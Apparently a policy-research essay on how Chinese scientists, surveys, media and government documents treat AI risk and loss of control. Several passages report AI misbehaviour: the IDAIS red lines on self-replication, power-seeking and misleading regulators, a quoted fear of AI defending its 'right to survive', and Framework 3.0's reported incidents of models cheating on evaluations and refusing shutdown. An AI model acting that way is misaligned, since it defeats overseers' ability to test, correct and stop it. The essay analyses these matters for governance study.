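By 2021 he was more worried. He and six co-authors published a paper on the security risks of AGI, which they traced to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machine "consciousness" that nobody can control. Logogram finds the paper muddled. For example, it recommends evolutionary algorithms as a way to give AGI human values, but says a paragraph later that this would be extremely difficult and would require simulating a whole human brain.

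In 2023 Huang signed an American open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. In a 2025 interview he said that the right response to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. That view is hard to reconcile with a pause, but he gave no sign of regretting signing the letter.

Zhou's "45-degree law", which he presented in Shanghai in 2024, holds that safety should improve in step with capability, so that a graph of one against the other would be a diagonal line. Taken literally, it would require a developer to hold back a model whenever safety research lagged, though Zhou hasn't usually put it that way. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), he proposed five levels of AGI at the 2025 conference, with safety standards for each. Systems at the fourth level, which would outperform 99% of human experts in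 many fields, should be able to reflect on their own behaviour.

### Scientists with other doubts

Zhang Bo thinks current methods are inadequate, though he doesn't conclude that AGI is impossible. He argues that expert systems built on hand-written knowledge were rigid and that the systems that replaced them, which learn from data, are fragile and hard to explain or control. He wants researchers to combine the two approaches.

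He also differs in placing the danger in existing AI. In 2022 he told a conference in Wuzhen that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots became as intelligent as humans, but that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant neural networks that their own designers can't reliably steer. He was worried about biased algorithms and fraud with faked videos, and dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons. On other occasions he has said that humans would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a commercial reason to stress such problems.

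A scientist can also take the danger seriously but think it distant. Huang has consistently predicted AGI for around 2045, and he first expected it to come from imitating the brain. Tan Tieniu doubted that AI could reproduce human intelligence as a whole, so he had less reason to worry about the danger.

Scientists like Tan rarely appear in English-language collections of Chinese views on AI risk, because compilers usually look for expressions of concern. Logogram, for instance, chose Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo partly because they were among the most vocal on safety.

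### Comparing Chinese and American experts

The same problem affects the most direct comparison of the two countries, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), which collects public statements by Chinese and American experts and policymakers. For China, Wasil and Durgin first searched for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the ambiguous term for AGI, and used the results to find further keywords, such as the Chinese for "existential risk" and "alignment" (making an AI system's goals match human intentions). They prioritized officials and senior academics who advise the government. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated whatever had no English version. For the United States they followed a similar procedure, focusing on policymakers and testimony to Congress.

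The same fears about AI appear in Chinese and American sources. A paper from Peking University predicted that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. Fang Binxing, a network security specialist at Guangzhou University, wrote in 2020 that AI systems prepared to harm people to defend their own "right to survive" would be a disaster for humanity. In the United States, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told senators that a powerful enough system without safeguards might threaten all of humanity. The clearest difference was that Chinese sources also treated politically forbidden content as a safety problem.

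These quotations can't show that experts in the two countries are *equally* worried, because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate over whether those risks are likely. If 5% of experts in one country feared extinction and 60% in the other, a researcher could still easily find five alarming quotations from each, and the two lists would look much the same.

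Wasil and Durgin acknowledged that their method was subjective and that they had not tried to be comprehensive. They described the Chinese scholars who had raised existential risks as an "influential minority", but their method does not indicate how small that minority is.

The two lists also quote different kinds of speaker. The Chinese quotations on safety come from academics and a standards committee, while most of the American ones come from members of Congress or witnesses at congressional hearings. One of those witnesses, Yoshua Bengio, works in Montreal. The Peking University paper appears to be the one Huang co-wrote in 2021, so counting both the paper and his statements would count him twice.

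### Open letters

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. More than 370 experts and executives had signed it when TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) appeared. The three researchers were Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua. They made up less than 1% of the signatories, a small share for a country with so many AI researchers. But the organisers were American and the text was in English, so the share reflects who heard about the statement as well as who agreed with it.

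A statement of October 2025 went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Yao was among its almost 65,000 signatories, according to the Future of Life Institute, which ran the campaign. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports that Zhang Ya-Qin signed too. Both are senior professors at Tsinghua. Signing the statement is a stronger position than agreeing that a risk deserves attention, because it means opposing a goal that the head of Alibaba, among others, has publicly adopted.

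### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Chinese and Western scientists drafted longer texts together through the dialogues. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the series with Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

The scientists first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. They wanted governments to define "red lines", things an AI system must never do, and to be able to shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. During training and again before release, developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators that their systems would not cross these lines. The scientists also asked developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

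At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they spelled out the red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
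- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

The other lines depend on the last one, because a test is useless if the system can deceive the testers. To enforce the lines, the scientists proposed that governments register AI models and training runs above a certain size. They also wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on an international audit of its AI rules. Few governments would welcome that, and China has repeatedly objected to outside interference in how it regulates technology.

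IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, makes three main proposals. National safety authorities would meet in an international body and agree on how to report incidents and respond to emergencies. Developers whose models passed a set level of capability would have to present a "safety case" before release, meaning a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments and philanthropists would fund research into verification, so that one state could check another's claims about its AI systems without trusting it. This last proposal addresses the main obstacle to an agreement between rivals, but the verification methods are not yet ready.

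The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about deception. Earlier statements had mostly described future dangers, but now the scientists wrote that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. They called for safety assurances from developers, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. The signatories included the former diplomat Fu Ying and two staff members of CAICT. Concordia AI saw a growing consensus among leading Chinese and international experts, but its assessment isn't neutral because its head, Brian Tse, also signed.

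The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, focused most on immediate problems. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society") gives the statement in both languages. The scientists expected that, within a year, people with very few resources could carry out some cyberattacks that had previously required a state. They thought biological misuse would follow. The statement mentioned loss of control only near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead.

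The scientists mainly asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, through "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They considered delay especially important for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall such a model after release. This would be a burden for China, where many leading developers release open-weight models. The scientists also wanted developers of these models to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, and they said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate the response.

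### The Singapore Consensus and the international report

*Strengthening global AI Safety* reports that Singapore hosted a conference in 2025 that led to the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities backed by more than 100 experts from 11 countries. The experts sorted the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a fourth area, on how societies can withstand AI failures and misuse that were not prevented. It also gives more attention to models that behave differently when they detect a test, and to developers that now use AI to supervise other AI. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, which act on computer systems as well as answering questions. One is that a human should be able to interrupt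 an agent.

Five Chinese participants (Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou and Tse) sit on the 14-member steering committee. The contributors include staff from CAICT, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, which build or test models.

The contributors could agree so widely because the subject was research. They argue that countries can share most safety research with little or no harm to their competitive position, and they describe the text as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". The Straits Times' *AI pioneer calls for digital trails and clearer accountability for AI agents* (2026) calls it a "non-binding framework". The contributors took part in their individual capacities, so a Huawei engineer's participation doesn't commit Huawei to anything.

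Governments had a more direct role in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. Zeng was probably China's nominee, since his name appears among other countries' representatives in the author list. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also contributed to the report.

A government that nominates an expert shows that it accepts the subject deserves an official assessment, and a scientist's personal signature can't show that. But the experts had full discretion over the content, so Beijing didn't have to approve any particular finding. Taking part also didn't require believing that AI might cause extinction, because the report describes the disagreement over that question.

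### What signing committed anyone to

None of these texts bound anyone. The open letters expressed an opinion, the Singapore documents set research priorities, and the dialogue statements mostly contained recommendations for governments and companies. Scientists who ask for an international regulator aren't promising to create one, and they lose nothing if it is never created.

The Beijing statement repeated the call to spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety, a request that some signatories could have acted on themselves. Huang, for example, signed it as chairman of the Beijing academy, a large AI laboratory that, according to Logogram, has not been a major producer of safety research. He has said elsewhere that investment in dealing with the risks should match the enthusiasm for development, but doubted that this was realistic.

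Zhou attended the Shanghai dialogue but isn't listed as a signatory, although two researchers from his laboratory are. Yet Logogram credits that laboratory with some of the largest and best safety work in China, including much of the best testing for dangerous capabilities. In this small sample, whether a scientist signed is a poor guide to how the scientist's institution spends its money.

### Sincerity, access and numbers

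Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo mostly spoke in Chinese, often to audiences in China, and nobody promoted their remarks abroad. As Logogram points out, this is a good reason to doubt the suspicion of some foreign readers that Chinese scientists say these things to reassure rivals. Officials give some experts a message to repeat, but experts have considerable freedom on questions that the leadership hasn't settled. Vanity is a more plausible motive than deception. Some may want to be seen among the world's far-sighted scientists, which would fit people who took up the subject recently and have said little of substance, but not Huang or Zeng.

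These scientists also have access to powerful people. After the Beijing dialogue, the participants presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. The organisers didn't name the officials, and hosts tend to describe their own meetings favourably. In July 2025, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate known for his warnings about extinction risk, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The official summary of the meeting mentions safety only in general terms.

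Zheng, who briefed the Politburo in April, had the most direct access to China's leaders. Three months later, he told the Shanghai conference that AI in charge of its own training might "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI notes that he hadn't previously spoken in public about the safety of frontier AI. The warning took up one slide of his talk, and it doesn't show what he told the Politburo, let alone whether its members agreed. That June, the Carnegie Endowment judged that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about AI safety but that their immediate priority was using AI to stimulate growth.

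It is even harder to tell how many other Chinese scientists share these fears. About 25 people working in China signed at least one of the first four dialogue statements, including some executives, policy scholars and think-tank staff. The organisers chose whom to invite, and their lists don't show who stayed away or declined to sign.

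## Surveys of opinion and studies of Chinese media

Unlike a list of signatures, a survey can measure how common a fear is. But few researchers have surveyed people in China about long-term AI risk, and their respondents have mostly been students or people already interested in AI. Larger international polls include China but cover AI products rather than catastrophe.

### Students at two elite universities

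*Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024), by two researchers at Peking University, questioned 1,028 students in April 2024, about half of them at Peking University and half at Tsinghua. The researchers recruited through "Treehole", online message boards open only to current students of each university, and paid each respondent a random sum of between 3 and 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80). Students gave their WeChat IDs to collect the money, and this also stopped anyone from answering twice. Because students chose whether to take part, those with an interest in AI may be overrepresented.

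Corvino and Li closely modelled several questions on American polls, mainly by the polling company YouGov and the research group Rethink Priorities.

| Question | Chinese students, 2024 | US adults, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35% for, 43% against | YouGov: 58–61% for, 19–23% against; Rethink Priorities: 51% for, 25% against |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% agree, 64% disagree | YouGov: 44% say very or somewhat likely |
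| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% agree, 33% disagree | Rethink Priorities: 67% say at least moderately likely |
| Worry about AI's effects in daily life | 49% largely unworried, 31% concerned | Rethink Priorities: 72% largely unworried |
| Government should regulate AI | 85% for, 6% against | 55–82% for, in three polls |

The students were much less supportive of a pause than the Americans, but the polls differed in more than the respondents' nationality. The American polls date from 2023, the year of the open letter calling for a pause, and the pollsters told respondents that technology leaders had signed it. Support was lower when Rethink Priorities wrote that "some" leaders had signed instead of more than a thousand. The students answered a year later, and their question, as Corvino and Li print it, didn't mention the letter. They also attended the two most prestigious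 universities in China, while the Americans were adults of every age and level of education, so students at top American universities would make a fairer comparison.

The gap on extinction is even less certain. YouGov asked how likely the threat was, whereas the students were asked whether they agreed that it was possible. Rethink Priorities got lower estimates than YouGov when it asked Americans about extinction within 10 or 50 years, so the American figure depends a good deal on the question. The students were also less likely than Americans to be unworried about AI in daily life, which doesn't fit the view that Chinese people are simply complacent.

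When asked about the most likely causes of human extinction, the students ranked misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Americans had also ranked AI last in response to a nearly identical question, so the result is not particular to China.

But when the students ranked the risks of AI itself, surveillance or loss of privacy received the most first choices (27%), and existential risk came second. When Corvino and Li also counted the lower rankings, existential risk fell behind misinformation but stayed ahead of political tension, inequality and bias. This is probably because a minority of students cared a lot about existential risk and many others ranked it low. Someone can also think that AI is unlikely to kill everyone and still worry about that more than about a biased algorithm.

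According to Corvino and Li, 76% of the students and scholars in AI-related fields who answered a 2023 Chinese survey thought strong AI was achievable. Neither that survey nor the one of students at Tsinghua and Peking University represents the general public. Students at Tsinghua, the more scientific of the two universities, were less likely than those at Peking University to expect AI to surpass humans, so the results don't suggest that technical knowledge always makes people more confident about such machines.

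Corvino and Li consider two of their questions political. Most students said the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 61% rejected the statement that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Both majorities match official policy, so some students may have given the answer they thought was safe. Americans also favour regulation, which makes the first result more believable, but they risk nothing by telling a pollster they oppose it.

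The students had reason to be careful with anything connected to WeChat. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the app removed a user's private joke about a remark by Xi before it reached a colleague. But one of the researchers, replying to comments on a forum version of *Survey*, recalled that the students they met were casual about taking part and mostly amused. The researchers hadn't needed official approval.

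The students ranked surveillance first, although they may have been thinking of companies more than the state. Fear probably distorted the answers about extinction and machine intelligence least, since the government had no obvious preferred answer on those topics.

### Why a third wanted a pause and nearly everyone wanted rules

The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence is a Beijing research organisation run by Zeng Yi. For its report *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), Zeng and three colleagues collected 566 anonymous online responses from across China within a week of the open letter's publication. They don't say how they found the respondents, but 92% already knew about very large AI models and many worked in AI.

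Of these people, 27.4% supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Another 5.7% wanted to pause all research on large models, bringing total support for some kind of pause to 33%. Nearly 31% opposed a pause, and almost 30% thought it would have no effect. Yet 90.81% said that an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large model used in social services.

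These figures are compatible, because the percentages imply that 143 of the 173 people who opposed the pause also wanted mandatory frameworks. Some opponents explained that the benefits of large models outweighed the drawbacks, or that people should respond to the challenges without stopping development. About 84% of respondents expected the models to benefit them personally, and 86% expected them to benefit society.

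The two proposals also differ greatly in what they would require. A pause would stop specific work on a specific date. A framework could be anything from a page of principles to a licensing system, and the question covered only models already in use, not the training of more powerful ones. People who worry about unemployment, fraud or loss of control could all support a framework while imagining different rules. There is no obvious reason to oppose one unless the rules would burden one's own work. Even among people who worked on large models, 46% of whom opposed the pause, 81% backed a framework.

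The answers offered may have widened the gap. Respondents could say that a pause wouldn't work, and many did, but this doesn't show whether they thought a pause would be desirable if every developer complied. The researchers reported no equivalent answer for frameworks, so people who doubted that rules would work may still have said yes.

The 91% is therefore good evidence that people familiar with AI accept regulation in principle, but weak evidence that they worry about long-term risk. The written comments are more relevant. Supporters of a pause mentioned loss of control, the enslavement of humanity and the destruction of the world, along with unemployment and misuse. The researchers didn't publish how often each fear came up. They do say that 0.15% of participants gave an answer about the danger of competition between nations, but that would be less than one person out of 566.

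### International polls

The polling company Ipsos questioned 23,532 adults in 32 countries online in March and April 2026. According to Malay Mail (2026), 85% of respondents in China said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 55% across all the countries and 38% in the United States. In China, 83% said these products made them excited, compared with 33% in the United States.

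In 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents already saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that this share had risen by nine percentage points by 2025. Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025) describes a different poll, by the communications firm Edelman, in which 54% of people in China embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17% in the United States.

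None of these figures measures concern about long-term risk. The Ipsos question is about products and services, which most people would take to mean the chatbots and apps they use. Someone can enjoy these and still, like Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, fear what much more capable systems might do.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, asked people separately about worries and benefits. In China, only 10% of respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, but 67% were concerned about negative outcomes. The problem they most often reported experiencing was inaccurate output, which is very different from losing control of a superintelligence.

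In the same study, 63% of Chinese respondents said AI regulation was required, far fewer than in the student survey, and 69% thought existing safeguards were sufficient. Some of the support for regulation in the other surveys may therefore reflect approval of what the government already does rather than a demand for more. The study covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. Stanford HAI cautions that such online samples can overrepresent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, though the researchers found that differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education.

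There is also a dispute about whether the optimism is genuine. Asterisk's *China’s Last Bus* traces Chinese attitudes to the 1990s, when more than 24 million people lost their jobs in state enterprises while others grew rich in the new economy. Many concluded that they had to catch every new trend or be left behind for good, which the anthropologist Xiang Biao calls a "last bus" mentality. In 2023 more than 250,000 people in China paid for rudimentary AI courses, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have an AI agent installed on their phones. Someone who takes up AI out of fear might still tell a pollster that it is beneficial, because learning to use it seems necessary.

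This is a good objection to treating the polls as a measure of happiness with AI, but it rests mostly on history, and the essay cites no survey that separates enthusiasm from fear of missing out. Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately. In 2025 Chinese respondents were among the most excited, and fewer than half were nervous. The two feelings can also go together. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), an edition of the same 2026 survey, reports that across all 32 countries people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous and the most likely to be excited. In any case, the fear that Asterisk describes is mainly of being left behind, which would encourage people to adopt AI faster.

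### What Chinese readers learn from Western essays

Media coverage is better evidence of which arguments people in China can easily find. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026), a British diplomat on sabbatical examined 61 mainland Chinese items, including news articles, posts by WeChat accounts and threads on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Each discussed at least one of four essays that expect superintelligent AI within a few years:

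- "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which wants the United States to stay ahead through an AI version of the Manhattan Project (13 items);
- "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence (6 items);
- "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, which describes an American and Chinese race to superintelligence (over 20 items);
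- "The Adolescence of Technology", by Amodei, on the main dangers of powerful AI and how to defend against them (over 20 items).

The summaries generally took the arguments seriously. A day after Amodei's essay appeared, the WeChat account AI Era told its readers that AGI was approaching and that its power hung over humanity like a sword of Damocles. Duff estimates that coverage of Amodei's essay and coverage of "AI 2027" each probably reached over a million readers.

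Duff found that 85% of the items were neutral and describes the overall pattern as sympathetic. But "neutral" means that the writer took no position, so the figure doesn't show that Chinese journalists agree with the essays. Not all of the articles appeared because of interest in safety, either. About a year after Aschenbrenner's essay was published, his hedge fund's returns brought it a second wave of attention.

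China was the topic the writers most often left out. Only 43% of the items mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% for items about "AI 2027", whose plot is hard to retell without the race, and 18% for those about Amodei's essay. The financial news provider Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities". AI Era cut everything about China from its timeline of "AI 2027".

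Readers who relied on these versions would learn why AI might escape human control, but not that some of the people warning about it also see the Chinese government as a danger. They might then overestimate how willing those people are to cooperate with China. The original essays all appear to be freely accessible in mainland China, so anyone who reads English can compare them with these versions.

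An earlier and smaller study, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, examined nine items from news media, a forum, blogs and the video site Bilibili. It suggests that patterns of censorship might reveal what the government thinks about AGI. That would require knowing who made the cuts. Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably did, since some articles discussed China openly, and adds that readers may find technology more interesting than geopolitics. A cautious editor would remove an attack on the Party from an essay on any subject, so such cuts are weak evidence of the government's views on AGI. The fact that the warnings about losing control stayed in is more informative, because it means editors evidently didn't think them dangerous to print.

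Duff included only items that discussed these essays, so can't say how much Chinese writing on AI ignores the subject. Coverage grew from the earliest essay to the latest, but this is weak evidence that interest is rising, because some of the essayists were more famous than others. Duff's conclusion that there was no coherent state-led narrative about such AI dates from May 2026, before state media attacked American calls for a slowdown that September.

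### From opinion to policy

Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, so they have less need than an elected government to follow public opinion on AI. One of the researchers behind the student survey told forum readers that the views of citizens and the Party sometimes conflict. Public opinion can have little effect on policy in a democracy too. Majorities of Americans polled in 2023 wanted a pause, but none happened.

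The opinions of elite students may matter more than most people's, because many graduates of Tsinghua and Peking University will have influential careers. But most will take many years to reach senior positions, and developments in AI may have changed their views by then.

The media could influence policy sooner. Duff, drawing on Sheehan's work on how China makes AI rules, argues that Western essays may reach officials through the writers who summarise them. Duff's own evidence covers only the first step, Chinese coverage and discussion of the essays. State-affiliated institutions took up three of the four essays. The state news outlet The Paper covered "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy".

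## What Party and government documents say

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework is one of the most detailed official Chinese lists of AI risks, and each version has been bolder than the last about loss of control. But TC260 ranks far below the Party leadership, and the framework is not binding. Judging how seriously the state takes the danger therefore also requires looking at the leadership's statements and the rules companies must obey.

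### Three versions of one framework

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024 to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. According to CNA, it contained China's first explicit scenario of a future loss of control over AI. The framework says it cannot rule out that AI might one day obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Western researchers would recognise this scenario, but "cannot rule out" is a very weak way to acknowledge a danger because it leaves open how likely the danger is and when it might arrive.

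A year later, version 2.0 added a step to the scenario, in which AI undergoes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it gathers resources and seeks power. Such a leap would be harder to manage than gradual progress, which would let regulators test each new model and stop when they saw something alarming. Version 2.0 also introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, the principle concerns threats to human survival and development, including the possibility of "AI breaking loose".

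Under the countermeasures described in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should build in "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Developers should also leave sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training to stop terrorists from learning how to make weapons. The data restriction is fairly concrete. The emergency controls are less convincing because they would do little good once a system had copied itself elsewhere, which is what the scenario describes.

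Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates and wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy considerations. A researcher surnamed Wang told China Daily (2025) that the new section went beyond familiar topics such as "harmful content" to address humanity's long-term survival. These are individual interpretations, but they show that informed Chinese readers didn't take the passages as routine language about reliability.

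TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, says in its preface that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend", with models that learn and optimise by themselves and recursively improve. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build even better AI. The preface adds that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control.

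The 2024 document described what future AI might do. The 2026 document describes a possible cause of losing control as already under way, but still treats loss of control itself as an open question. It lists loss of control last, after automated cyberattacks and the spread of digital risks into the physical world, and introduces it as a longer-term concern. The preface contains a call for vigilance but no proposal that anyone slow down.

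| Version | Wording on loss of control | Notable additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | The first explicit scenario |
| 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come before the same behaviour | A principle of preventing loss of control; emergency stops; a scheme for grading risks |
| 3.0, September 2026 | AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" that might exceed human foresight and control | A separate scheme for managing the risks of AI agents |

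The newest version also discusses real incidents in which models cheated on evaluations and refused orders to shut down, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean analysis ("China's chilling AI risk warning"). Its appendix on agents would give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible. A person would have to approve high-risk operations, and when an agent was retired, its operator would cancel its credentials and end any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to managing employees from hiring to departure. These are practical precautions against agents going wrong in an office or factory, and some would also make it harder for a more capable system to acquire power unnoticed.

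### Everything else on the list

Loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks that Sheehan and Singer counted in version 2.0. Others include falling demand for labour and criminals using open-weight models to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer could not tell from the document how the Party ranks these risks. They noted that controlling politically sensitive content had been the main reason for China's binding AI rules until then, and they expected it to remain so.

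Version 3.0 is broader still. According to OhmyNews, it covers "cognitive warfare", harm to cultural diversity, and illegal information that threatens ideological security. It also classifies losing supplies to other countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI, in the same category as flaws in the models. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

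OhmyNews concludes that Americans fear technology escaping from humans, while China fears technology escaping from the order of state and society. This contrast is slightly oversimplified, because the same document also covers systems that resist shutdown. Still, it shows why quoting only the lines about self-acceleration would be misleading. A Chinese official can regard both a rogue model and an American chip embargo, which Beijing would like lifted, as AI *anquan* problems.

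Officials who presented version 3.0 to the public also said little about rogue models. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What framework 3.0 focuses on"), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the CAC, said that China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails in models. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies test themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators spot-check. Better testing would also help against long-term risks if it covered them.

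### What legal force the framework has

A company that ignores the framework breaks no law. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said on state television in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!") that the framework is guidance, but also a ruler that regulators can measure a company's conduct against. This is plausible because the CAC guided the drafting, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("Framework 3.0 released"). The CAC also decides whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public, so companies have good reason to care about its preferences even when they aren't compulsory.

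The framework can also become binding in stages. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk framework of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards in January 2025, four months after version 1.0. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European standards project in China, lists five grades of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious". The grade depends on how intelligent a system is, and on where and how widely people use it.

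By October 2025, though, the standards that Sheehan and Singer reported as finished and in force were about labelling AI-generated content. Those labels help control information but do almost nothing to address loss of control. Labelling was a natural place to start because engineers know how to do it, whereas nobody yet knows how to certify that a very capable model will stay under control. The scenario about machines seeking power may not turn into rules as quickly as the labelling provisions did.

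A less flattering view is that the CAC uses frameworks in place of law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the regulator has not hurried to issue new binding rules since its measures on generative AI, and keeps its influence through annual updates from TC260. The two views are compatible, since a regulator can use guidance both to avoid burdening industry now and to prepare the text of later rules.

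### The Central Committee and the Politburo

The most authoritative text is the decision that the Party's Central Committee adopted in July 2024 at its Third Plenum, a meeting that usually sets the direction of economic reform for years. Sheehan took its clause on a system for overseeing AI *anquan* to be about public safety. He told China Media Project that the Party had earlier used the term mostly for ideological security and political stability, but that the decision and some of the explanations published afterwards tended to group AI with large-scale industrial safety, which he considered closer to Western usage.

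Other state texts soon did the same. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, from early 2025, found references to AI safety in high-level government plans for public safety and emergencies. This supports Sheehan's interpretation, because the officials who handle floods and explosions have no particular interest in censoring chatbots. The Central Committee evidently thought AI might cause a large accident, but its clause is too short to show that it considered anything worse, such as human extinction. The clause also doesn't describe the system, whose form Sheehan called "up for debate".

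In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, which included a lecture by Zheng Nanning. According to the official summary, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as unprecedented opportunities. He called for laws, policies, application rules and ethical norms, along with technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would be "safe, reliable and controllable". The summary did not specify the risks, and its headline was about self-reliance and practical applications.

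Officials have repeated this passage faithfully. In Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun lists laws, policies, application norms and ethics in the same order, 17 months after the session. He also called for prompt safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control", a day after condemning American "fearmongering". These statements are consistent if Beijing accepts that the danger exists but objects to American companies deciding what to do about it. The repetition shows that the Politburo's language became an instruction for the whole government, though an official may repeat it without having thought about superintelligence.

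The State Council has been more specific about weapons. In November 2025 its information office published a white paper on arms control that described the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, as "increasingly prominent". In *AI Safety in China #24*, Concordia AI says it thinks this was the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight that danger. The white paper also calls for weapons to remain under human control. Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber threats don't mention AI, even though TC260, a much lower body, had covered nuclear and biological misuse two months earlier. Concordia AI suspects that the drafters singled out chemicals because China had just helped host an international workshop on them.

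### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference for the first time in July 2026. According to NDTV, he said in his speech that authorities should pay close attention to both "intrinsic and derivative" risks, and that AI should always remain under human control. The statement about human control repeated Xi's 2023 initiative almost word for word, but it was more prominent this time because Xi said it in person, before a large international audience, and made risk one of the speech's four main points. The others were open innovation, exchange between civilisations and better global governance, which included China's new organisation for AI cooperation.

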